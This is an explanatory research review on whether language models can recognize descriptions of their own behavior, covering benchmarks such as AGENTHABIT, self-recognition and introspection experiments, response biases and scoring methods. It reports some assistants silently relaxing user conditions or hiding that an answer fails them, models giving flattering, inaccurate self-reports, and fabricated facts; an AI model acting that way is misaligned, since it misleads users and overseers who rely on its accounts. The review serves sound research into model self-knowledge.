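# Can language models recognize descriptions of their own behavior?

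## What the test asks of a model

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, and companies train such models to act as assistants. These assistants differ measurably in how often they ask questions before starting a task, how much they search the web and how readily they admit mistakes. Researchers test whether a model can tell its own behavior from that of other models by showing it a piece of writing, a habit or a set of rules and asking whether it is the model's own. The results bear on how far people can trust a model's descriptions of itself.

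Here is an item of this kind. A user wants a week in a city-center hotel at a price that no hotel there charges. Four anonymous assistants deal with such requests in different ways:

- Assistant A explains that the request is impossible and leaves it there.
- Assistant B explains the conflict and proposes something feasible.
- Assistant C relaxes one of the conditions without mentioning it.
- Assistant D gives an answer that appears to meet every condition, and hides the fact that it does not.

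Which of these is you?

The descriptions paraphrase four labels from a catalog of assistant behavior in *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 18 models through 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and a separate model assigned the labels without knowing which model's work it was reading. A model's answer can therefore be checked against its labeled behavior. Most GPT and Claude models behave like B, while Qwen's models and especially Google's more often break or change the conditions without making this clear. The researchers also asked 14 of the models to pick the option that best described their typical behavior, ten times each with the options shuffled. All 140 answers were B, but on average the models had behaved that way in 42.8% of the relevant cases.

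That questionnaire is similar to the item above, but its options were possible behaviors rather than descriptions of particular models. No published study seems to have given ordinary frontier models a set of anonymous descriptions, one per model, and asked each model to pick out its own, so the evidence has to come from experiments that each cover part of the task.

### Outputs, tendencies and policies

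The simplest thing for a model to recognize is its own output. In one test from *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of cognitive abilities, a model continues a 128-character snippet of text. The testers set its continuation beside the human original, and the model must say whether it is ENTITY 1 or ENTITY 2. The model has no memory of writing the continuation once that conversation is over, so it has to judge by style.

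A behavioral tendency is harder to recognize than a single output, because no single output contains it. A tendency is how often, or in what way, a model acts in a given kind of situation, measured over many trials. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measure one by disputing a model's correct exam answers and counting how often it gives in. A third-person description states a tendency without naming the model or addressing it as "you", as in "this assistant rarely asks clarifying questions". If someone else wrote the description, the model can't recognize it by its style. The model's answer is a self-report, meaning an answer to a question about its own behavior. It counts as self-recognition only if the model correctly tells its own outputs or tendencies from those of others.

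Another kind of description is a policy, a text that says how a model should behave. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) wrote three policies of about 150 words each, put one in a model's prompt and had the model describe itself. They then gave the description to a second model and checked whether its choices on a set of preference questions moved toward the first model's. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the description raised the match by 0.185, almost as much as the policy text did (0.198). Descriptions that models wrote without any policy produced no gain. Babu and colleagues caution that the contrast does not show why those descriptions failed, since a model given a policy can read the specification in its prompt. This difference is a good reason to treat policies separately from tendencies, because recognizing rules it has just read mostly tests a model's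 reading, and a model can know its developer's rules and still break them.

A yes-or-no question is easy to ask, but a model can pass without recognizing its own behavior, because a model that accepts every favorable description will accept a favorable description of itself. Testers therefore have to include descriptions of other models and count how often the model wrongly accepts them.

Choosing among several descriptions requires a model to compare them, and it gives a clear chance level, which is 25% with four options. But a bias toward certain positions on the list can also affect the choice. While screening models for their experiment, Babu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B reversed its choice 78% of the time when they swapped the order of the two options. Researchers who don't shuffle the options could easily mistake this bias for a preference.

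The model can rate how well a description fits it or estimate how often it does something. Ratings can capture differences of degree, but the model must put a number on conduct that may be embarrassing. Blandfort and Pawar found that direct estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with measured behavior, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. When they asked which of two situations would bring out the behavior more, the correlation rose to 0.22. Comparisons may just be easier, but they also let the model avoid giving an incriminating number.

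### What "itself" can mean

"The model" can refer to more than one thing. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models on five accounts of what "I" refers to, including the weights, the running instance and the whole model family.

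A model's weights are the numbers set during training. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once and produce many personas, or characters. The Assistant is the default persona, which developers shape after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a large body of text. A description can be true of the Assistant but false of the same weights playing a villain in a story. A product name such as Claude Opus 5 refers to a particular released version. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, defines our conversation partners more narrowly, as virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation rather than abstract models.

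The correct answer can depend on what "you" refers to. Song and colleagues compared whole behavioral profiles on a scale where 1 means identical. The three GPT-5.6 models had an average similarity of 0.93. The three Claude models averaged 0.77, slightly below the average for all pairs of models, with a particularly large gap between Opus and Haiku. A Claude model that reasons from what "Claude" is like could therefore pick the description of a different Claude model. If "you" means a single conversation, it is unclear what a tendency measured over hundreds of runs would belong to.

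In practice, most researchers measure a named version under a plain assistant prompt and then question that same version. This works well enough, although reading text in the prompt can change the model's choices. Babu and colleagues found that two runs of the same model matched at 0.979, but when a model first read its own self-description, the match with its earlier choices fell to 0.918. Unrelated prose of the same nominal length had a somewhat smaller effect. A recognition test also puts descriptions into the prompt, so it may slightly change the behavior being described.

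### How a model could know

The easiest way for a model to know its identity is to be told. Operators often do this by putting a name in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used prompts such as "You are ChatGPT" and found that models tended to favor the name of whichever model they identified as at the time. A false name would presumably mislead them in the same way.

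However, a model cannot tell from its name alone how it handles impossible hotel requests. It could draw on text about itself in its training data, such as documentation, reviews or forum complaints. Combining the name with these remembered facts would be out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. But most writing about a model appears after its release, so its training data will often contain more about its predecessors.

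Training may also teach a model about its own behavior without any text about the model. When developers reinforce some of a model's outputs and discourage others, they might also give it some ability to describe the behavior they are shaping. The best evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues, whose work Babu and colleagues summarize, fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way and found that the models could describe the behavior without having been trained to describe it.

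The current conversation is another source. It usually contains some on-policy text, which is text the model itself generated. A model can infer its habits from its earlier replies, as any other reader could. Researchers can supply better evidence. When Blandfort and Pawar put a record of a model's measured behavior into its prompt, the model predicted its own behavior better, but a separate model given the same record predicted it better still.

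The last thing a model could draw on is its internal state while it answers. Babu and colleagues review two relevant studies. Comşa and Shanahan describe a model correctly inferring its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, and count this as a minimal case of introspection. Lindsey inserted concepts directly into a model's internal activity and found that it had some awareness of them, but this awareness was highly unreliable and varied with context. Internal state seems more likely to help a model recognize its outputs than its tendencies. Text in its own style might trigger a signal of familiarity as the model reads it, but the share of past tasks in which it asked a clarifying question isn't part of its current state. The underlying disposition may still be detectable in that state, but that is a further assumption.

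Only some of these routes could give a model privileged access, meaning a way of knowing about itself that outside observers with the same evidence lack. But all of them can add to its situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. For example, a model that learns its name from the prompt and its reputation from the web has some situational awareness without introspection.

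### The same problem in people

Psychologists faced these difficulties decades ago. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some may have wanted to avoid looking silly, but they thought people accounted for their choices by applying general theories of why anyone would choose such a thing.

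In a second, more direct test, subjects read a file on a job applicant, judged the applicant, and then reported how five facts, such as good looks or a spilled coffee, had affected their judgments. Observers who had never seen the file estimated the same effects from one-line summaries. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.77 to 0.99. The subjects were very accurate about what had affected their judgments of the applicant's intelligence (0.94), but the observers were just as accurate (0.98), so the subjects' accuracy was not evidence of introspection. Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis found signs that the subjects had some access to their own reasoning.

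Whatever the truth about people, comparison with outside observers is the right test, and studies of models have adopted it. The observer is another model or a classifier, which gets the same material and the same question about the model under test. In a related control, the generic-agent question, researchers ask the same thing about capable AI assistants in general. They can also compute a self-advantage, which is how much better a model's answers fit its own behavior than the behavior of other models. Blandfort and Pawar use all of these checks and conclude that models' self-descriptions are largely generic.

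People also mistake generic descriptions for personal ones. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire and, a week later, a typed personality sketch with each student's name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. Of the 39 students, 34 rated the sketch 4 or 5 out of 5 for revealing their basic characteristics, and the average student marked 10.2 of the statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Forer argued that a statement can be true of a person without distinguishing that person from anyone else.

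Some statements about assistants are like that too. In the questionnaire by Song and colleagues, every model answered every time that it tailors its responses to the facts of the user's case, and the models did so 95.9% of the time. Because all the models gave the same accurate self-report, it would not help anyone find the right model in a lineup.

The closest human parallel to the lineup comes from a side test in a study of astrology, Carlson's *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), published in *Nature* as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985). Volunteers answered the 480 true-or-false questions of the California Personality Inventory, which yields a graph of 18 traits, and later tried to pick their own graph out of three. Of 56 people, 25 (44.6%) chose correctly, against a chance rate of one in three. But in a control group of 50 other people, whose sets of three did not include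 their own graph, 42% picked the one counted as correct, so the first result is little evidence of self-knowledge.

Carlson could not say why the subjects did so poorly. The graphs may have been hard to read, people may have shied away from unflattering profiles, the inventory may measure traits by which people do not recognize themselves, or people may just be bad at the task. Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, adds that the samples were small and that profiles drawn at random can look alike. Ertel was defending the astrologers against Carlson's verdict in a journal devoted to fringe research, but both criticisms are fair. Carlson's data rule out only a success rate above 57%, so a real but moderate ability could have gone undetected. A lineup of model descriptions could also miss a moderate ability if it has few items or if the descriptions are too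 similar.

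## What a correct answer would and would not show

A model can also pick the right description from a lineup without any self-knowledge. If an assistant from the hotel example correctly picks description B, there are several ordinary explanations to rule out before calling it self-recognition.

### Right answers without self-knowledge

The description may fit most assistants, just as the horoscope sentences in Forer's personality sketch fit most people. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) adapted Forer's method for GPT-4, using 13 statements about common design goals and traits of AI systems. Answers to such items may show how GPT-4 presents itself in different situations, but they can't distinguish it from another model built with the same goals. Blandfort and Pawar found the same problem when answers about AI agents in general predicted a model's behavior about as well as its answers about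 itself did.

A test can also miss self-knowledge when models behave alike. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about which questions it will answer correctly that other models' activity lacks. On full sets of math problems, classifiers using other models' activity did as well as classifiers using the model's own. But models often get the same questions right and wrong, so any private knowledge would be hard to detect. A lineup therefore needs descriptions of tendencies on which the models differ.

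A model may also pick whichever description makes the best impression. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, had ten models write questions meant to reveal their identity, answer them, and later pick out their own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, so both models mostly picked Claude's. The models chose in much the same way when asked which answer they preferred instead of which was theirs. These models are old, but the problem is general. If every model picks the most attractive description, the best-behaved model passes the test without recognizing its own behavior, and the others fail.

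Personality questionnaires have the same weakness. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found shifts toward socially approved answers as large as 1.20 human standard deviations for GPT-4. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether pairing equally desirable statements would reduce the bias in nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 invented characters, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, trying to impress produced a statistically significant shift in the flattering direction on all five personality traits for all nine models. When they compared paired statements instead, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.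 The paired format recovered the characters' assigned personalities somewhat less well, but that seems acceptable. Testers could do the same with a lineup by having raters score how good each description sounds and using only descriptions with similar scores.

In yes-or-no tests, a model may just say yes too readily. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, showed ten models texts that the same ten had written. GLM-4.5 said it had written nearly half of them, though it had written only a tenth. In a second task, where the models chose the writer from a list, GPT-4.1 always named itself. It would have scored perfectly if tested only on its own texts, even though it was wrong about all the others.

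The bias can also run toward no. Most models in that study usually answered no, and a model that always did so would have scored 90%, because nine in ten texts came from another model. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned two-option questions about legal texts into yes-or-no questions and put them to five models. In English, all five chose no 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent option in the original questions. Four of the five also gave more no answers when asked whether they disagreed, where no means the opposite. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Testers have to measure this bias for each model and wording.

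The order of the options can also determine the answer. With four options, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini 1.0 Pro had no such bias with two options but strongly favored the last ones with three or five. Shuffling the options stops this bias from favoring any particular description, but the bias can still hide a model's ability to recognize its own. A model that always picks the first of four shuffled options will score 25% even if it can recognize its description.

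Public text is harder to rule out, because it can contain real information about the model. If reviewers have written that a certain assistant apologizes a lot, that assistant can match the description to its own name, and so can any other model that has read the reviews. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) shows how convincing such borrowed knowledge can look. It compared models' answers about which of two names they recognized better with separate measurements of how well they knew each name. Taken together, the models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the measured ranking. But each model's answers tracked how widely known a name was among all the models (about 0.6) and had almost no relation to its own record on the names it knew (about 0). The answers reflected how famous the names were, which was a good guide to what models know on average.

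### Counting false alarms

The effect of saying yes too often is easiest to see in numbers, which are invented here. A model reads many descriptions one at a time and says "that is me" to 90% of its own and 85% of those of other models. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share it gets right on its own descriptions and the share it gets right on the others:

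(90% + 15%) / 2 = 52.5%

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If one in four descriptions describes the model's own behavior, a "yes" from this model raises the probability that a description is about its behavior from 25% to only 26%.

A measure called d-prime, written d′, separates the ability to tell descriptions apart from the readiness to say yes. It assumes that every description gives the model some impression of fit, which we can treat as a score. Scores for other models' descriptions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for the model's own descriptions follow the same curve, shifted up by d′. The model says yes whenever the score passes some threshold, and a lenient threshold raises hits and false alarms together. The distance between the curves is then

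d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Here z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.85) is 1.04, so d′ is about 0.25. A value of 0 means that the model can't tell its own descriptions from others at all. A value of 1 would allow a model with no bias toward yes or no to answer 69% of the questions correctly.

A model that said yes much less often, to 15% of its own descriptions and 10% of the others, would have the same d′ of 0.25. The two models differ in how often they claim a description, but they are equally bad at telling their own descriptions from the others.

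Davidson and colleagues applied the same assumptions to choices among several options, where the model picks the option with the highest score. Under these assumptions, a model with a d′ of 0.25 would pick its own description out of four about 32% of the time, if nothing else influenced its choice.

### Why 25% is the wrong comparison

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model shown four descriptions picks the one of its own behavior 55% of the time, far above the 25% expected by chance. But an outside observer shown the same four descriptions is right 52% of the time.

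A model that ignored the text and picked at random would score 25%. The observer scored 52% by reading the descriptions and using public knowledge, including knowledge of which description sounds best. So the model needs no special access to itself for 27 of the 30 points by which it beats chance. In d′, the model scores about 1.0 and the observer about 0.9.

Even the remaining three points might only mean that the model is better than the observer at interpreting the descriptions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that models had no advantage in predicting whether their own answers were correct, and that Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama did. A weaker observer could have made Llama look introspective. Each model should therefore also act as observer for the others. General skill at this kind of puzzle will help a model with descriptions of any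 model, but if it has self-knowledge, it should do especially well on descriptions of its own behavior.

If an observer does as well as the model, the test provides no evidence either way about whether the model has self-knowledge. Similarly, a stranger who reads my name off my badge doesn't show that I have forgotten it, because I could know my name and also be able to read it there.

A difference of three points is also far too small for the usual number of models. If 14 models make one choice each and a little over half are right, the standard error is

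√(0.55 × 0.45 / 14) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points. A 95% interval around 55% would run from roughly 29% to 81%. If the model and the observer made their mistakes independently, it would take over 4,000 choices from each to detect a true difference of three points reliably.

Asking the same models repeatedly may not make an estimate for models in general more precise. Ten answers from each of the 14 models make 140, and if they were independent, the standard error would fall to about 4 points. But if eight models always pick correctly and six always pick wrongly, the repetitions add no information and the standard error stays at 13 points. For their AGENTHABIT questionnaire, Song and colleagues collected 3,220 answers to 23 questions from 14 models. The repetitions help average out position effects and random variation within each model, and more questions give a better picture of how those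 14 models perform. But any claim about models in general still rests on a sample of 14, or effectively fewer if several come from one family and behave alike.

### What counts as introspection

Even if a model beat a good observer by a clear margin, researchers would still disagree about whether it had introspected. Introspection is usually thought to involve privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you have a way of knowing you are hungry that other people lack.

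Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, don't impose this requirement. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes the model's inner workings and those workings helped cause it. They asked a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They don't count this account as introspection because it most likely imitates how human writers talk.

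Comșa and Shanahan do accept as introspection the case in which Gemini inferred its sampling temperature. The model wrote a sentence about elephants, then judged from it whether the temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote a plain fact about the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting it wrote about hordes and "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". They accept this case because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. Any reader could have drawn the same inference, but they don't see this as a problem, since on some accounts of human introspection people also understand themselves by applying the theories they use to understand others.

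In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AGENTHABIT, argue that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up, he can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused the report, but he hasn't introspected. Their own definition requires a process that gives information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with unlimited resources could examine the network in detail or run it thousands of times. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) points out that one could instead limit the observer's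 information, for example by withholding the training data.

Song, Lederman and colleagues then repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at settings from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences and for those of other models. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than other models were. But accuracy was no better than chance in every condition, so there was no successful self-report to explain. The results are good evidence that these models can't reliably report their temperature, but they are little evidence about whether a model has privileged access to anything else.

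Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, finds the stricter definition more compelling than Comșa and Shanahan's. The paper credits a model with noticing an injected concept only if the model does so before mentioning it, when the model could not yet have inferred the concept from its own words.

In a lineup, a model that works out its habits from its earlier replies in the conversation could meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard but would fail the stricter one, since an observer can read the same replies with as little computation. But outsiders need a lot of computation to measure tendencies. AGENTHABIT needed 258 runs per model. If a model could correctly state such a tendency in one short answer, with no help from public text or its earlier replies, it would probably do better than any outsider who used as little computation, and so could in principle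 meet the stricter standard.

### A further requirement, and two experiments that fell short

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a language model does uses its internal states. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses an internal representation of the review, and nobody calls that introspection. They therefore add a second condition, which they call second-order computation. The model must have a representation about another of its representations, such as "my answer was a guess", and must produce its report from it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity gets too large would often be right, but it would not represent the model's own processing.

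They applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one kind, researchers derive labels from a model's internal activity and ask the model to predict them. Ji-An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read short accounts of good and bad deeds, then sorted the accounts into two groups by the model's internal activity. They showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label new ones, which it did much better than chance.

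Singh and colleagues suspected that the labels could be guessed from the text. For labels that followed the main direction of variation in the activity, they trained simple classifiers on the model's input embeddings, the numerical codes for words before the network processes them. These classifiers matched or beat the model. Other labels came from a detector trained to spot unethical deeds. When the researchers shuffled the ethical labels used to train it, the detector picked out an arbitrary direction in the activity, unrelated to ethics, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

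The input-only result is the more convincing of the two. A model might have access to meaningful internal states and still be unable to learn to report an arbitrary one from a few hundred examples, much as people can report hunger but not the firing rate of a random group of neurons.

In a related design, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the correct and false answers appeared across the model's layers. They sorted each measurement into three levels and asked the models to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict.

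| Model and answer whose strength it predicted | Language model | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, correct answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, correct answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the language models from 30, so this was not a fair comparison of how well they learn. The classifiers' results still show that the names alone contain enough information to reach these scores, perhaps because they reveal how common each name is. The scores therefore can't show that a model introspected. The classifiers' results also don't establish whether the language models actually used the names.

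The other kind of experiment is concept injection, where researchers alter a model's internal activity directly and ask whether it notices. Nothing in the prompt reveals the change, so noticing it requires privileged access. But a model that notices something odd could say "injection" without knowing what caused it. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between injection and nothing unusual, it reported an injection in 48.5% of these trials and in just 10.9% of those with a real one. Llama 3.1 70B also got a third option, manipulation through the prompt. Under one wording, it called real injections "injections" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time. It chose "nothing unusual" much less often than in normal trials, so it did notice that something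 was wrong, but it could not tell whether the cause was an injection or the prompt.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are incapable of it. They admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, and that a model could pass their three-way test without it. This is a weakness in their standard, because no lineup or questionnaire could satisfy it without evidence about the model's inner workings. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) addresses the more practical part of the critique by comparing a model's reports against fake interventions, random disturbances of similar strength, and an observer that reads only the visible output. So far it has fully matched the strength of the disturbances for one of its eight models.

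There is also evidence for privileged access. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior did so better than other models could. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanations of its answers with explanations from models of other families that had given the same answers. In every family tested, the model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior. Access to a written chain of reasoning might account for part of this advantage, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce one. These explanations concern particular answers, though, and a model might explain one answer well without knowing how often it behaves that way. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is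 neither universal nor reliable.

### Whether privileged access is needed

For many purposes it doesn't matter how a model came to know something about itself. People learn their blood type from a laboratory and find out from others that they snore, and they can still act on this knowledge. A user who asks an assistant whether it will check before deleting files needs a true answer, and accurate documentation is as good a source as introspection. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up a record of its own measured behavior could make accurate statements about itself without an introspective mechanism.

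Song, Lederman and colleagues reply that a self-report of this kind is no different in practice from an external evaluator's report. Introspection would be valuable because it could reveal things that evaluators have not found. A model that relies on public records has little information about its own behavior when it is newly released, when a habit appears only in one company's private system, or when nobody has thought to test for the behavior. An outside observer would have the same problem. Both would probably guess from what assistants are usually like and make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right.

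This is a good argument for requiring privileged access when someone wants to use a self-report in place of a measurement, but the requirement is too strict for self-recognition. To recognize a description of itself, a model only has to distinguish its own behavior from that of other models, and it could learn the differences from public records. A model that accepts 85% of descriptions of other models as descriptions of itself has not made that distinction, wherever its knowledge came from.

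## Do descriptions of behavior identify a model, and do models choose the right ones?

A model can pick out the description of its own behavior only if models behave differently and the descriptions capture the differences. Both conditions hold fairly well for current models, since a simple classifier given labels for how two models carried out a task can usually tell which model was which. But in the published experiment closest to testing whether models can pick out their own descriptions, the models' answers about themselves matched other models' behavior almost as well as their own.

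### Differences that words can capture

Differences in style are the easiest to find. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to name the model behind each response. It was right for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Word choice alone was nearly enough, since a classifier trained on responses with their words in random order still reached 88.9%. Accuracy was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased every response, and 58.1% with one-paragraph summaries. The models evidently differ in content as well as wording, and a description can state that content in other words.

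A classifier can only name models included in its training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of that data and then tested the classifier on Grok's responses, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A newly released model could have similar trouble recognizing a description of itself if its training data cover only older models.

Sun and colleagues also had a language model compare pairs of responses and describe what was typical of each source. It described ChatGPT's responses as detailed, with frequent headings and bold text, and Claude's as concise and plain. They did not test whether anyone could identify the models from these descriptions. The descriptions are relative, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was concise compared with GPT-4o and might seem wordy compared with another model.

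*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) measured how well plain-language differences identify a model. GPT-4o read pairs of responses to the same prompt and proposed contrasts, such as formal versus friendly. Two other models compared each pair on each contrast, and a linear classifier used their judgments to predict which model wrote each response. In real user conversations, the classifier distinguished Llama 3 70B from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. Its accuracy was 72% with a baseline list of ten common contrasts written by GPT-4o. Accuracy also depended on the task. It was 97% for GPT-4o and Llama 405B on math problems that both had solved, but only 71% for two older models' news summaries.

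Dunlap and colleagues tested the method on answers by GPT-3.5 and by people, and compared the results with differences that human annotators had found. The method found most of these differences but missed that GPT may fabricate facts. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o is bad at spotting the weaknesses of GPT models. If so, descriptions that a model writes for a lineup could leave out some of the faults that would help to identify that model or its relatives.

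### Profiles of how models work

Most of these contrasts concern how a response reads. Song and colleagues built AGENTHABIT to describe how models carry out tasks. Three of the researchers and three language models examined 408 records of eight models at work and proposed 716 differences between them. After merging and pruning, 23 axes remained. Each axis is a question about behavior with three to five possible answers. One axis, for example, is whether the assistant asks the user questions before its first substantive answer, after it, both or never. Others cover web searches, checks on results, sources, and how the assistant words a correction after the user complains.

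Song and colleagues then had the eight models do 17 new tasks, three times each. A linear classifier received the labels for two models' runs of the same task and predicted which model had produced which. It was trained only on the other 16 tasks, so it had no examples of how either model handled this one. Across the 28 pairs of models, it was right 92.2% of the time. When the labels instead rated each run on ten basic human values, such as security or achievement, accuracy was 72.8%. This is a good reason to write lineup descriptions about concrete habits and leave out values.

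The full benchmark covered 18 models and 86 further tasks, for a total of 4,644 runs. Song and colleagues built a profile of each model from some of the tasks, then searched the profiles built from the remaining tasks for the most similar one. Random matching would pick the right model less than a tenth of the time.

| Tasks in the first profile | Matched to the same model | Matched to the same family |
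|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 63.8% |
| 9 (10%) | 80.2% | 98.9% |
| 43 (50%) | 89.9% | 100% |

A description based on a single task is therefore unreliable, since it will often fit another model better. When descriptions cover more tasks, nearly all the remaining mistakes are between models in the same family. A lineup should record these mistakes separately, because a GPT model that picks another GPT model's description is much closer to the right answer than one that picks Gemma's.

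The labels contain errors. Three people labeled 17 of the runs on every axis, and all three agreed in only 47.3% of cases. The model that labeled the benchmark matched the human majority label, where there was one, 83.5% of the time. So when a model's description of itself contradicts its profile, the profile will sometimes be wrong.

A profile also holds only under a particular prompt. When Song and colleagues instructed Gemma 4 31B to ask the user questions both before and after its first answer, the rate at which it did so rose from 6.3% to 52.7%. An instruction to cite sources throughout had little effect, raising the rate from 4.1% to 6.6%. A description that was accurate in testing may therefore be partly false in a product whose system prompt changes some of the model's habits.

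Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on 258 runs by Claude Opus 5, but its profile came no closer to that of Opus. The similarity was 0.604 before training and 0.601 after, where 1 means identical. Style seems easier to pass on. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. The comparison is loose because Gemma 4 12B was trained only briefly and the Qwen model had no earlier training as an assistant. But it is quite possible for a model to write like another model while keeping its own working habits, so tests of style and of habits could give different answers about which model it resembles.

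### What models choose

None of this requires the models to know anything about themselves, but Song and colleagues also tested self-knowledge by giving 14 of them a questionnaire with one multiple-choice question for each axis. The questions and options are in the third person. For example, one asks how the assistant frames a revision after the user has identified a problem. But every question begins by telling the model to think about its own behavior, and the instructions ask what it usually does, not what an ideal assistant should do. The model therefore doesn't have to work out that the questions are about itself.

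On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9% of the axes, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Scores ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Song and colleagues also compared each model's answers with the behavior of the other 13 models. The answers matched on 48.7% of the axes, nearly as often as they matched the model's own behavior (50.9%), which makes the 50.9% weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

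| Model | Answers match its own behavior | Answers match other models' behavior, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.2% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 43.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8% | 46.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 50.9% | 48.7% |

The average self-advantage is only 2.2 percentage points, or half an axis. The spread among the 14 models gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the true value could easily be zero. Seven models' answers fit their own behavior better than the other models' behavior, six fit it worse, and one fit both equally well. About seven-eighths of the improvement over random choice remains when the answers are scored against the other models' behavior.

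The 48.7% also measures how well the other models' answers match each model's behavior, because the average over all pairs is the same in either direction. So you could learn nearly as much about how a typical model in this group behaves from another model's questionnaire as from its own, even though the other model was not trying to describe it. An observer asked about the right model might have done better still.

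Claude Opus 5 looks like an exception. Its answers fit its own behavior on 13 of the 23 axes, but fit another model's behavior on only about seven. Stock answers about good assistants wouldn't explain this, because they would have fit the other models about as well as those models' own stock answers did. This is the best sign of self-knowledge in the data. But Opus's difference is the largest of 14, and the largest measured difference usually overstates the real one. Opus could also have learned about its habits from documentation. Asking the other models the same questions about Opus would be a way to check.

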